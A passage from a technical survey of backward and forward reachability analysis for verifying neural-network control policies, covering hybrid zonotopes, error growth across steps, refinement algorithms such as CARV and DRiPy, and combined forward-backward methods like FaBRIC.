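Zhang, Zhang and Xu first considered the learned pendulum of Vincent and Schwager, which has two state variables and one hidden layer of 12 neurons. They computed 50 backward sets in 0.89 seconds. Reachable polyhedral marching, the exact method that moves from region to region, took 69.8 seconds to find the same sets.

The 78-fold difference overstates the advantage, because marching returns a list of polyhedra, while the other program returns a hybrid zonotope, a system of equations that still has to be solved. The five-step set has 60 binary factors and therefore 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. Only 31 of them satisfy the equations, one for each polytope in the set. The 50-step set has 600 binary factors, and Zhang, Zhang and Xu report no safety test for it.

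The second example includes the test. Its system has a position and a velocity, and the policy has hidden layers of ten and five neurons, with actions limited to between −1 and 1. Building the five backward sets took 0.007 seconds, and solving the five mixed-integer programs took 0.56 seconds, 80 times as long. The test certified the system, while BReach-LP and a refined version of it raised false alarms because their boxes overlapped the initial states. Zhang, Zhang and Xu did not compare their method with guided partitioning or DRIP, which are tighter than either version of BReach-LP.

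Both systems have only two state variables, so the examples give little evidence about larger systems. The number of binary factors depends on the number of neurons and steps, not directly on the number of state variables. However, more state variables usually allow more on/off patterns, which the solver may have to search through.

### How the description grows, and what it costs to shrink it

Each backward step adds another copy of the network to the set's description. The policy in the second example has 17 ReLUs, including the two for the action limits. By the formulas of Zhang, Zhang and Xu, each step adds 104 continuous factors, 17 binary factors and 87 equations. After five steps, the set has 522 continuous factors, 85 binary factors and 435 equations. The description grows linearly with the horizon, but the number of combinations a solver might have to consider doubles with every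 binary factor.

Order reduction replaces a set with a simpler one that contains it, so the result is no longer exact. *RAZeR* (2026) divides the methods for ordinary zonotopes into two groups. Boxing methods replace the surplus generators with a box around them, and absorption methods lengthen the generators that remain. Suppose a zonotope in the plane has the generators (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, −0.2). Boxing the last two gives (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), which merge with the first two into (1.4, 0) and (0, 1.4). This halves the number of generators and increases the area by about 4 per cent, from 7.52 to 7.84.

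In a constrained or hybrid zonotope, the analyst can solve an equation for one factor and then delete both the factor and the equation. Zhang and Xu point out that the equation still holds in the smaller description, but the deleted factor no longer has to stay between −1 and 1. In the pentagon example, deleting ξ₃ restores the full square, which is 14 per cent larger than the pentagon.

Binary factors matter most for the solver. Letting one of them take any value between −1 and 1 makes it an ordinary factor, and the new set contains the old one. For the single ReLU above, this produces the triangle

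max(0, z) ≤ y ≤ (z + a)/2,

whose upper edge is the upper line of the relaxation in the previous section. Relaxing all the binary factors turns the mixed-integer test into a linear program.

Zhang and Xu proved that for a union of two constrained zonotopes, relaxing the binary factor gives exactly the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both. Zhang, Zhang and Xu cite this result to claim that the relaxation of their backward sets is the tightest convex one, but the scalar example is a counterexample. Its backward set [0.5, 1] is already convex, and relaxing β enlarges it to [0, 1]. The relaxed set is still a valid enclosure, but intersecting with the target can make it looser than the convex hull.

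A set whose relaxation equals its convex hull is called sharp, and its description can be large. In *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025), the relaxed sharp set for a region defined by a network with two inputs and 20 neurons has 2,047 generators and 1,792 equations. The construction of Ortiz and colleagues represents a network of that size with 80 continuous factors and 60 equations.

Zhang and Xu measured the error of their reduction in a forward analysis of a vehicle model with four state variables. After one step the reduced set had an error of 8 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for an earlier relaxation based on constrained zonotopes. The reduction was slower than the exact calculation, taking 0.079 seconds in total compared with 0.062. It could save time only in later steps, when the exact description has grown.

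*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) relaxes only some of the neurons, to keep the number of binary factors within a limit the user sets. The method first runs CROWN to find the unstable neurons, since only these need binary factors. It then ranks them by the area of the triangle that relaxation would introduce and relaxes enough of them to meet the limit. If the limit is high enough, the result is exact.

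Zhang and Xu's method also covers recurrent networks, which carry hidden values from one step to the next. The state alone does not determine the next state in these networks, and repeating a one-step backward calculation would lose the hidden values. The method instead builds a set of pairs, each containing an initial state and the state t steps later. The initial states of the pairs whose later state lies in the target form the t-step backward set.

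### Nonlinear dynamics and smooth activations

Hybrid zonotopes have flat faces, so they cannot describe a curved function exactly. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023), by Zhang, Zhang and Xu, encloses the dynamics in a union of polytopes and then adds the equations for the policy and the target as before. The result is an over-approximation, so a failed test can again be a false alarm. Hybrid zonotopes can still represent the graph of a network exactly if its activations are piecewise linear, such as leaky ReLU, but networks with smooth activations such as tanh must also be enclosed.

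The paper compares two ways to enclose a curve with N breakpoints. OVERT, which BReach-MILP also uses, needs 4N − 4 continuous factors and 2N equations. A method based on special ordered sets, an older optimization tool, needs 2N + 2 continuous factors and N + 4 equations, but its enclosure is looser because it allows the same maximum error everywhere. Both methods need N − 1 binary factors.

Like DRIP, the method can repeat the calculation over a smaller region, in this case a box around the computed backward set and the policy's actions there. It only needs to shrink the box along variables that enter nonlinearly, and each of these requires solving two mixed-integer programs.

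The test system was a Duffing oscillator with two state variables and the nonlinear term x₁³. Each step adds 24 binary factors, nine for the cubic term with ten breakpoints and 15 for the policy's 15 ReLUs. Over five steps, one round of refinement removed most of the avoidable error, and further rounds took more time without improving the result. Results for a second policy, with two layers of five tanh neurons, also stopped improving after one round. In both cases the computed sets contained all the sampled states that reached the target.

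*Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) instead allows products and powers of the factors. Such sets can have curved boundaries, but testing them is no longer a linear problem, even with the binary factors fixed.

### Reaching a goal with constrained zonotopes

Zhang, Winn and colleagues, in *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, use backward sets to choose actions. In their system a fixed network already acts on the state, and a second input u can correct it:

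x′ = f(x) + B₁π(x) + B₂u.

They look for states from which some sequence of corrections leads to a goal, which requires an under-approximation. They replace a nonlinear f with a linear function and bound the approximation error. They then shrink the goal by that bound and compute the exact backward set of the shrunken goal under the linear model. If the goal is 0.1 wide and the error can be up to 0.02 in either direction, the shrunken goal is the middle 0.06. Any correction that reaches the shrunken goal in the linear model also reaches the original goal in the nonlinear one.

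One method replaces the single hybrid zonotope with a list of constrained zonotopes, one for each on/off pattern that can occur, and uses linear programs to discard empty ones. Like exact polytope methods, it enumerates the pieces one by one, and the list can grow quickly. When the list becomes too long, the method keeps only a well-spread selection. Dropping the rest is sound for certifying that the system reaches a goal, but would not be for certifying that it avoids an unsafe set.

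They tested the method on a simulated car with three state variables, moving 0.1 units per step, and a network with two layers of five neurons. With a three-step horizon, the car reached the goal from every sampled start in the computed set. They also report a ten-step plan that reached the goal when the uncorrected network missed it. The starting position printed for this plan is 1.9 units from the goal, further than the car can travel in ten steps, so it is presumably a misprint.

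### Zonotopes, boxes and polytopes compared

Boxes are the simplest zonotopes, with one generator along each axis. Allowing the generators to tilt can make an enclosure much tighter. A parallelogram with generators (1, −1) and (0.1, 0), a slanted strip like those that arise from position and velocity, has an area of 0.4, and the box around it has an area of 4.4. But an ordinary zonotope is still convex and symmetric, and needs a new enclosure after every intersection. The other representations trade more computation for more freedom of shape:

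| Representation | Shapes | Work per backward step | Size over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Convex, sides along the axes | Two optimization problems per state variable | Constant |
| Convex polytope | Convex, flat faces in any direction | Bounds on the network for every face | Can gain many faces |
| List of constrained zonotopes | Any finite union of polytopes | A linear program for each candidate piece | Pieces can multiply |
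| Hybrid zonotope | Any finite union of polytopes | Filling in matrices | Linear, but combinations grow exponentially |

Boxes and hybrid zonotopes differ mainly in when the solver runs. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) computes a box by minimizing and maximizing each state variable, and the next step starts from that box. With an exact encoding of the 17-ReLU policy above, each step would require solving four optimization problems with at most 17 binary variables each, however long the horizon. However, every new box adds extra states. The hybrid zonotope adds none, but its test for step 5 contains 85 binary variables, and a test for step 50 would contain 850.

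It is less clear whether one hybrid zonotope is better than a list of simpler sets. In a two-step forward analysis by Zhang and Xu in 2022, the hybrid zonotope took 0.15 seconds and a list of constrained zonotopes took 0.31. The safety test was also faster, since one mixed-integer program replaced many linear programs. Zhang, Winn and colleagues nevertheless chose the list, because most combinations of binary factors in a hybrid zonotope give empty sets. A list requires processing every nonempty piece, while a hybrid zonotope relies on the solver to rule out the empty combinations quickly.

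Neither is practical yet for large policies. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool that includes hybrid zonotopes, reports that they work only for small networks because the mixed-integer programs are hard to solve. Akinwande and colleagues also cite poor scalability as one reason backward analysis has received far less attention than forward analysis.

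## Measurements of how error grows from step to step

Most multi-step methods compute each backward set from the one before it. If the first set is too large, the second is computed from too large a target, and the excess can grow with every step. Each enclosure P̄ₖ still contains the true set Pₖ, because enlarging a target never shrinks its backprojection set. This error can therefore prevent certification but cannot produce a false certificate. The practical question is how many steps back the analyst can go before the enclosures overlap the initial states.

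### Where the error comes from

Rober and colleagues trace the error to the relaxation of the policy, the relaxation of the dynamics and the shape of the enclosing set. The dynamics add no error in BReach-LP, and the policy adds none in BReach-MILP, but both programs enclose the result in a box, which can still add error.

Each kind of error enlarges the target for the next step. A larger target has a larger backreachable set, so the program has to relax the policy over a wider region. For a ReLU whose input lies between −r and r, the gap between the upper line and the true output is r/2 at its widest, so doubling the range doubles the gap. The gap grows faster for curved dynamics. A straight line joining two points on x² whose x-values differ by h lies up to h²/4 above the curve, so doubling the range quadruples the gap unless the program adds more line segments.

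The shape used to enclose the set causes error even when both relaxations are perfect. A box around a slanted set has corners that the true set lacks, and the next step back includes every state that leads to those corners.

### A square that doubles in area at every step

Suppose each step of a system rotates the state by 45° about the origin, and the target is a square centred there with sides along the axes. The true backward set is always a square of the same size. After one step it is tilted, and the smallest box around it with sides along the axes is √2 times as wide and has twice the area. The next step rotates this larger box and encloses it again, which doubles the area once more. After ten steps the box has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the true area and is 32 times as wide, although the true set coincides with the target again.

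This example has no policy to relax and its dynamics are linear, so all of the error comes from the boxes. Control theorists call this error the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it because rotating the generators gives the exact set at every step.

The same effect occurs in forward analysis. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) compares two programs on a simulated quadrotor over ten steps. The program that passed intervals from step to step returned infinitely large sets in up to 95 per cent of cases. Shen and Chou's own program, which also stores how the state variables depend on one another, produced much tighter sets in a similar runtime.

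### The second step of a one-ReLU system

The scalar system x′ = x + ReLU(x) shows the effect of relaxing the policy. Its target is [1, 2] and its actions range from 0 to 2. The true backward sets are [0.5, 1] after one step and [0.25, 0.5] after two. A single relaxation gave [0.2, 1] for the first step. Define the relative error as

(computed size − true size) / true size,

so that zero is perfect. The first enclosure has length 0.8 instead of 0.5, an error of 0.6.

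For the second step, [0.2, 1] becomes the target. Some allowed action leads into it from anywhere in [−1.8, 1]. Over that range, the relaxed policy satisfies

0 ≤ u ≤ (x + 1.8)/2.8.

The smallest state x that passes satisfies x + (x + 1.8)/2.8 = 0.2, so x ≈ −0.33. The largest is 1, because the relaxation allows an action of zero at x = 1. The second enclosure is therefore about [−0.33, 1], and the relative error rises from 0.6 to 4.3.

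Most of this increase comes from the new relaxation rather than from error carried over in the target. With the exact policy, the loose target [0.2, 1] would lead back to [0.1, 0.5], which still has an error of 0.6. A single new relaxation applied to the exact target [0.5, 1] would give about [−0.07, 1], an error of 3.3.

Relaxing the policy again over each new enclosure removes the new error. Starting from the exact target, the second pass gives about [0.22, 0.5] and the third gives exactly [0.25, 0.5]. Starting from [0.2, 1], the passes settle at [0.1, 0.5], because refining the second step cannot correct its target. The analyst has to refine the first step before moving on, or keep the first step's constraints in the calculation.

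### Concrete, symbolic and hybrid analysis

Let F(x) be the set of all next states that the relaxed model allows from x. Concrete analysis looks one step ahead and keeps only the previous enclosure:

P̄ₖ = box around { x : some x′ in F(x) lies in P̄ₖ₋₁ }.

Symbolic analysis looks for a whole chain of states that ends in the unsafe set A:

P̄ₖ = box around { yₖ : yₖ₋₁ ∈ F(yₖ), …, y₀ ∈ F(y₁), y₀ ∈ A }.

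The symbolic method draws a box only around the possible values of yₖ, so the corners of earlier boxes cannot become targets. In the rotation example, the symbolic box has exactly the right size after an even number of steps and twice the right area after an odd number, so the error never accumulates.

Including more steps makes the optimization problem larger. For linear dynamics and a relaxed policy, each problem is still a linear program, and Rober and colleagues found these programs fast enough to solve with every step included. With a mixed-integer encoding, each extra step adds another set of binary variables, as it does for hybrid zonotopes.

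Hybrid analysis limits the length of the chain. It takes several concrete steps, then goes back to an earlier enclosure and recomputes the latest set symbolically from there:

P̄ₖ = box around { yₖ : yₖ₋₁ ∈ F(yₖ), …, yₖ₋ₙ ∈ F(yₖ₋ₙ₊₁), yₖ₋ₙ ∈ P̄ₖ₋ₙ }.

Rober and colleagues tried this on a ground robot with nonlinear dynamics, adding a symbolic step after every third concrete one. The symbolic boxes were tighter than the concrete ones, but they still became looser over time. Some error came from the concrete steps in between, and the true sets became less box-shaped.

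Of the three algorithms for linear systems, BReach-LP is concrete. HyBReach-LP keeps the constraints of all later steps and requires each state in the chain to lie in the enclosure for its step. ReBReach-LP first runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon, then relaxes the policy again over the resulting boxes and solves a second round of programs with the later constraints included.

Applied to the second step of the scalar example, without cutting the region into pieces, they give:

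| Method | Second enclosure | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | [−0.33, 1] | 4.3 |
| HyBReach-LP | [−0.11, 1] | 3.4 |
| ReBReach-LP | [0.14, 0.5] | 0.4 |
| True set | [0.25, 0.5] | 0 |

HyBReach-LP corrects the loose target. The relaxed policy is exact over [0.2, 1] because the ReLU is always active there. The chain can reach [1, 2] only if it passes through [0.5, 1]. But the program still relaxes the current step over the wide region [−1.8, 1]. ReBReach-LP relaxes that step over [−0.33, 1], which removes most of the remaining error.

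### Measurements on a double integrator

Rober and colleagues measured the same three programs on a double integrator, a model with a position and a velocity in which the action sets the acceleration. The policy had two layers of five neurons. They compared areas after the last of five steps, with and without two changes that speed up the linear programs:

| Method | Final relative error | Original runtime | Runtime with speed-ups |
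|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.54 s | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.24 s | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.41 s | 1.43 s |

An error of 24.5 means the box has 25.5 times the necessary area. Spread evenly over five steps, this is a factor of 1.9 per step, close to the doubling in the rotation example. Keeping the later constraints removes 81 per cent of the final error and, with the speed-ups, takes no extra time. ReBReach-LP removes a third of the remaining error but takes 70 per cent longer.

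ReBReach-LP takes longer partly because it solves more linear programs. With n state variables, N pieces per step and a horizon of T steps, BReach-LP solves 2nNT programs and ReBReach-LP solves 2nN(2T − 1). For two variables, 16 pieces and five steps, BReach-LP solves 320 programs and ReBReach-LP solves 576. Both counts grow linearly with the horizon, but the later programs also contain more constraints.

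These errors understate how much of each box lies outside the true set. Rober and colleagues measured error relative to the area of the smallest box around the true set, which they estimated from random simulations, rather than the area of the set itself, so even a box with a perfect score would have corners outside the set. The measurements also cover only one small policy and one target, so the ranking of the programs is more informative than the size of the errors.

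### Why finer cuts still leave error

On the double integrator, Rober and colleagues split the region into up to 100 × 100 pieces and relaxed the policy over each one. Some error remained, even when measured against the smallest possible box, though finer splitting should make the relaxation error arbitrarily small.

The cuts tighten the bounds on the policy only at the step the program is computing. For each later step in the chain, HyBReach-LP uses one pair of bounds over the whole enclosure from that step. Suppose that enclosure is [−1, 1] and the policy is ReLU(x). At x = 0 the policy's action is 0, but the upper bound allows 0.5. A chain that passes through 0 can reach the target using an action the policy would not take there, however finely the program cuts the region at the start of the chain.

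Boxes make this worse because their empty corners give the chain more states to pass through and widen the region over which the bounds must hold. Rober and colleagues plotted two chains that begin in the fifth enclosure and reach the target through states outside the true backward sets. The program cannot exclude these states because it uses only the boxes. They concluded that the method needs other set shapes. Polytopes such as those of DRIP cut off many of these corners, and hybrid zonotopes avoid them entirely but make the final test harder.

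### Forward contraction becomes backward expansion

The closed-loop system also affects how errors grow, even if the program adds almost no error of its own. Mitchell showed in 2007 that systems whose trajectories converge are likely to be badly conditioned for backward analysis, because those trajectories spread apart when time runs backward.

Take a policy that halves the distance to the origin at every step, x′ = 0.5x, and suppose that each step of the analysis moves a boundary outward by 0.01. Forward in time, the system halves the old error before the new one arrives, so the total stays below 0.02. Backward in time, the old error doubles, and after ten steps it reaches

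0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23.

The true backward set has also grown 1,024-fold, so the relative error remains small. But the set of initial states stays the same size, and an initial state ten units outside the true set now fails the test.

With more than one state variable, the relative error can grow too. Suppose each step of the system halves distances along one diagonal of the plane and preserves them along the other. Ten steps back, a unit square aligned with the diagonals becomes a tilted strip 1,024 units long and one unit wide. The smallest axis-aligned box around this strip has about 513 times its area. Reducing that factor requires a shape other than an axis-aligned box; symbolic analysis cannot reduce it, because the error comes from enclosing the final set in a single box.

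For continuous time, Mitchell expressed the argument through a sensitivity matrix Φ, which gives the effect of a small change in the starting state on the state at a later time. It follows

dΦ/dt = JΦ,

where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the dynamics with respect to the state. Eigenvalues of J with large negative real parts make errors shrink forward in time. Reversing time reverses their signs.

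Mitchell's example is a small electronic circuit that switches its output at half the rate of its input, and which researchers had already verified by forward analysis. He calculated that in backward analysis an error could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more over a time interval as short as the one in his simulation. A method that encloses the set would remain sound but return a set too large to be useful. A grid solver might also miss unsafe states. Running a forward algorithm on the time-reversed system would not help, because the difficulty comes from the set itself, whichever algorithm computes it.

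The size of the backward sets therefore depends on what the learned policy does near the unsafe set. A policy that steers strongly away from an obstacle spreads nearby trajectories apart, which shrinks the backward sets. The six-variable quadrotor of Rober and colleagues is an example, since its first backward enclosure lay inside the obstacle. A policy that brings a vehicle to rest at a charging pad makes trajectories converge, so an obstacle right beside the pad can have a backward set that extends across much of the operating region.

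### Refining only the sets that matter

A loose enclosure does no harm if it stays clear of the states that would make the test fail. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, used this observation to decide where to spend computing time. Their algorithm, CARV, runs forward from the initial states:

1. It computes concrete sets, one step at a time, until one of them touches an obstacle.
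2. It recomputes that set symbolically, starting from a recent set that it has already refined.
3. If the conflict remains, it goes back to the initial states and recomputes the sequence in symbolic strides of limited length.
4. It continues with concrete steps if the refined set is clear of the obstacle, and otherwise reports that it could not verify safety.

The test used a simulated ground robot that had three state variables and had to pass two round obstacles within 52 steps. The policy had layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons.

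| Method | Verified safe? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete sets from 648 pieces | Yes | 540 s |
| Symbolic throughout | Out of memory after 40 steps | 390 s |
| Symbolic every ten steps | No | 9.7 s |
| CARV, strides of up to ten steps | Yes | 9.3 s |

CARV needed no refinement until after step 35, when a set touched the second obstacle. The fixed schedule took about as much time but left two sets overlapping an obstacle.

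Rober and How then enlarged both obstacles, whose radii were 2.2 and 1.6, until each method failed. The fixed schedule, using the only stride length that had worked originally, failed when the radii grew by 0.002. The method with 648 pieces worked up to an increase of 0.11. CARV worked up to 0.20 with strides of up to ten steps and up to 0.29 with strides of up to 24. No method that uses boxes could work beyond 0.33, so CARV had removed nearly all of the avoidable error.

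*Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) added a nonlinear quadrotor with six state variables. CARV verified it in 32 seconds, and the other three methods failed.

All of these results concern forward sets. Rober and How write that a similar approach would work backward, where the algorithm would refine an enclosure only if it touched the initial states. This would probably save the most time when the vehicle starts far from the obstacle's backward sets. But if the policy makes trajectories converge, the enclosures may reach the initial states early and need refinement in most steps.

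### Training policies so that their sets stay small

Standard training rewards good performance, regardless of how hard the policy will be to verify. Rober gives the example of a policy that learned to drive very close to a speed limit. Its simulated runs were safe, but even a slightly loose enclosure would cross the limit.

Shen and Chou add the size of the computed sets to the training objective:

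loss = task error + λ log(1 + total width).

The total width is the sum of the set's widths in every state variable at every step, and λ sets how much it counts. The whole calculation is differentiable, so training can adjust the network's weights to shrink the sets. Early in training the sets can become enormous, so Shen and Chou start with one-step predictions and gradually lengthen the horizon.

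Networks were tested on 1,000 random initial sets for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. The computed sets were much tighter than after standard training, with a slight loss of accuracy. At five times the usual horizon, however, the median volume of the quadrotor's sets was still 18.6 times the volume estimated from simulations. Splitting the ranges of the three rotation angles reduced this to 6.2 times. Both medians exclude runs whose sets became infinitely large, which happened in 42 per cent of runs without splitting and 24 per cent with it.

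*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues) penalizes the range of actions that a policy can produce when its input is slightly wrong. Policies trained this way could be verified for input errors up to nine times as large as those trained with standard reinforcement learning. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies a similar penalty to policies that control a robot from camera images. It passes the set only through a small network behind a low-dimensional bottleneck, which keeps the enclosure of possible actions informative. Its guarantee is statistical.

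The effect of this kind of training on backward analysis is uncertain. Smaller gaps between the bounds and the network would help in both directions. But a penalty on the width of forward sets also rewards policies that make trajectories converge, and by Mitchell's argument, converging trajectories make backward sets expand. A policy trained to be easy to verify forward could therefore be harder to verify backward. Shen and Chou measured only forward sets, so their results don't show whether this happens.

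Verification can also guide training without penalizing width. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses failed checks to find where the controller needs correcting, builds the corrections into the controller and verifies it again. It also describes earlier work on controllers that take one constant action in each cell of the state space, which removes the need to relax a network.

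Repeated checks slow training, but Rober points out that they need not be sound, since a sound check has to follow anyway. In an early test, an approximate calculation guided by simulations took 0.33 seconds and produced sets that looked similar to those from a symbolic calculation that took 31.8 seconds. He still describes efficient training of this kind as an open problem when the safe region is irregular and nonconvex.

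### Training from backward sets

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) computes the backward sets first and then trains a policy to follow them. The method starts with a planned path to a goal and places a zonotope around each point. From every state in one zonotope, some allowed action leads into the next despite any disturbance within the assumed bounds, and every zonotope avoids the obstacles. The zonotopes under-approximate the true backward reachable sets, as they must when the aim is to reach a goal.

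A separate small network for each step then learns to move states from that step's zonotope towards the centre of the next. The loss measures how far the next state lies from that centre, relative to the size of the next zonotope, which is first shrunk to leave room for disturbances. A value of at most 1 means the state is certain to arrive in the next zonotope, and values above 1 get an extra exponential penalty. Each network trains on 70 states, many near the boundary, where steering is hardest.

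For a simulated car with three state variables, training took seven to nine minutes for each of three paths. Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per path, with random starts and disturbances, and every run avoided the obstacles and reached the goal. They derived from this a statistical guarantee of 99.9 per cent for a new run drawn in the same way. For one path they also enlarged the starting set by 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and all the runs still succeeded.

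The zonotopes guarantee that a suitable action exists, but not that the network outputs it. Xu and colleagues offer no formal proof for the trained policy because they consider reachability tools impractical over so many steps, but their construction could make a proof easier. The proof would only need to show, for each step separately, that the network's actions take every state in one zonotope into the next. Each check would start from a zonotope fixed in advance rather than from the previous check's enclosure, so the error would not accumulate.

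## Benchmark comparisons of backward, forward and combined analysis

Most verification tools for learned policies work in the opposite direction from the methods described so far. Forward reachability analysis starts from the initial states I and computes every state the system can be in after one step, two steps and so on:

X₀ = I

Xₖ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x), w) : x ∈ Xₖ, w ∈ W }

The system is safe up to step T if none of the sets X₀ to X_T touches the unsafe set A. For a fixed policy, exact forward and backward analysis give the same answer. In practice both use enclosures, which can be larger than the exact sets. The excess lies in different places for each direction, so one can succeed where the other fails.

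### A robot that can pass on either side

Rober and colleagues constructed an example where the choice between forward and backward analysis matters. A simulated ground robot drives from left to right past a square obstacle, two units wide, centred at the origin. Its state is its position, and a policy with two layers of ten neurons chooses its velocity. If the robot starts in a unit square centred at (−5, 1), every route passes above the obstacle, and the forward method of Everett and colleagues certifies that the robot avoids it.

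Rober and colleagues then moved the starting square down to (−5, 0), so that the robot passes above the obstacle from some starting points and below it from others. The forward method encloses all possible positions at each step in a single convex set, which spans both routes and so covers the obstacle between them. It finished in 0.5 seconds without certifying the robot. HyBReach-LP, working backward with 12 guided pieces, certified the robot in 2.0 seconds. Because the policy steers the robot away from the obstacle, the backward sets stayed close to the obstacle and never reached the starting square.

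HyBReach-LP was also tested on a faulty learned policy that drove the robot into the obstacle from some positions. This time the backward sets grew until they overlapped the starting square, so HyBReach-LP correctly did not certify the policy.

According to Rober and colleagues, splitting the starting square in two and analyzing each half separately would make forward analysis work only if the cut followed exactly the line where the learned policy switches routes, which is hard to achieve in practice. Any piece that straddles this line contains starting points for both routes, so its forward sets eventually spread across the obstacle too. If the policy doubles the distance from the line at every step, halving the width of a piece delays the problem by only one step.

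Even a perfect cut might not be enough. A ReLU policy is continuous, so the exact forward set stays in one piece, with some states always connecting the upper group to the lower one. In the velocity field that the policy learned to imitate, a robot exactly on the axis slows down and stops at (−2, 0), just in front of the obstacle. By then, a robot that started slightly higher may have reached a point such as (3, 2). A convex set that contains both points also contains the line between them, which runs through the obstacle.

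The example therefore shows a weakness of convex forward sets, which cannot bend around the obstacle as an exact forward set would. Hybrid zonotopes could represent the exact set for this linear model. Convex backward sets have the same weakness when the states that lead to a collision form separate groups.

### Meeting in the middle

FaBRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues introduced in March 2026, combines the two directions. It divides the horizon into F forward steps and B backward steps, with T = F + B. To prove that the system avoids A, it computes forward enclosures X̄₀ to X̄_F and backward enclosures P̄₀ to P̄_B, then checks two conditions:

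X̄ₖ ∩ A = ∅ for every k from 0 to F

X̄_F ∩ P̄ⱼ = ∅ for every j from 0 to B.

The first condition rules out a collision up to step F. A collision at a later step F + j would require the system to be in Pⱼ at step F, which the second condition rules out. Proving that the system reaches a goal requires X̄_F to lie inside an under-approximation of the set of states from which the system must be in the goal after B more steps.

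The rotating system from the previous section shows why combining the two directions can help even if neither is better. Each step in either direction makes an enclosing box √2 times as wide. Suppose the initial and unsafe sets are both squares two units wide, and the horizon is ten steps. Ten forward steps produce a box 64 units wide, so the proof at step 10 works only if the centres of this box and the unsafe set are more than 33 units apart along one axis. With five steps in each direction, both boxes are about 11.3 units wide, and a separation of just over 11.3 units along one axis is enough.

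Backward steps usually take more computation because each one's optimization problem also contains the forward model. Akinwande and colleagues therefore used forward analysis for at least three quarters of the horizon in every test and left the question of how best to split the horizon to future work.

### Outer sets with DRiPy

FaBRIC handles the backward half of an avoidance proof with DRiPy, an algorithm that extends DRIP's repeated refinement to nonlinear dynamics. Each pass computes a box with mixed-integer linear programs, much as BReach-MILP does, and the next pass encloses the dynamics and the policy again over that box. In the tests, refinement stopped after ten passes or when a pass shrank the volume by less than about 1 per cent. DRiPy can start from the whole operating region, whereas BReach-MILP needs limits on the policy's actions to find its initial region.

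The tests used three systems. TORA (a cart on a spring with a rotating weight) and a unicycle model of a car each have four state variables, and the attitude control of a rigid body has six. For each system, Akinwande and colleagues trained a small, a medium and a large policy to imitate a model-based controller. The large policy had three layers of 200 neurons for TORA, one layer of 1,000 for the unicycle and three layers of 128 for attitude control.

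They compared DRiPy with HyBReach-MILP, a multi-step version of BReach-MILP. Both went back five steps from the unsafe set with symbolic analysis, which keeps all the steps in one optimization problem. The volumes for the medium policies were:

| System | Unsafe set | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one pass | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.026 | 0.139 (1 s) | 0.157 (3 s) | 0.041 (5 s) |
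| Unicycle | 4.0 | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 151 (55 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Attitude | 0.0004 | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 25,700 (91 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

Refined DRiPy boxes were more than 40 times smaller than those of HyBReach-MILP on the unicycle and more than 2,900 times smaller on attitude control, and they took less time to compute. The size of the policy barely affected the volumes.

The attitude figure partly reflects how badly HyBReach-MILP did. Its box filled 63 per cent of the operating region, so it excluded little. It often hit the 900-second limit per solver call, which loosened its bounds, and on this system it also used a coarser enclosure of the dynamics because it would otherwise have timed out. The refined DRiPy box is still about 290,000 times as large as the unsafe set, or roughly eight times as wide in each of the six variables. Nobody knows how much of the extra size is error, since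 the true backward set is unknown.

The unicycle test's stated operating region limits the car's speed to between −1 and 1, but the car starts at 1.5, which looks like a misprint. A backward search confined to that region would leave out the faster states, so it could not certify this car.

### Inner sets for reaching a goal

To find an under-approximation for the goal, Akinwande and colleagues start with an outer box and search inside it for the largest box whose forward enclosure lies within the target. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* outlined this plan two months earlier. The search itself can be heuristic, because the forward calculation certifies the result. There are three versions:

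- SHARP keeps the centre of the outer box and shrinks its sides, running a forward check for each trial size.
- CRISP samples states from the outer box, keeps those that certainly lead into the target, and fits the largest box inside their convex hull.
- CLEAN keeps the samples that fail and looks for the largest box that contains none of them.

The scalar system x′ = x + ReLU(x), with target [1, 2], shows how SHARP and CRISP differ. Its true backward set is [0.5, 1], and one relaxation gave the outer set [0.2, 1]. SHARP's set must be centred on 0.6, the midpoint of the outer set, so it can be no larger than [0.5, 0.7], which is 40 per cent of the true set. With dense samples, CRISP recovers almost all of the true set. SHARP's loss grows quickly with the number of variables. For six independent copies of this system, it would recover at most 0.4⁶, or about 0.4 per cent, of the volume.

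CRISP has trouble when the backward set has separate parts. In the system that maps x to |x|, the states that reach [1, 2] are those in [-2, -1] and [1, 2]. The convex hull of the successful samples also includes the gap between these intervals, so the forward check rejects the hull. CLEAN can find a set on one side of zero, but it needs binary variables for every failed sample, which makes its optimization problem harder.

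### BURNS and its reimplementation

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) presents an earlier method for nonlinear systems, which builds the inner set as a union of certified balls. The method samples a state whose simulated trajectory ends in the goal, then uses a mixed-integer linear program to find the nearest state that might miss the goal. Every state closer than that must reach the goal, so the distance gives the radius of a certified ball. The balls are square boxes under the paper's distance measure. The method repeats this for other sampled states.

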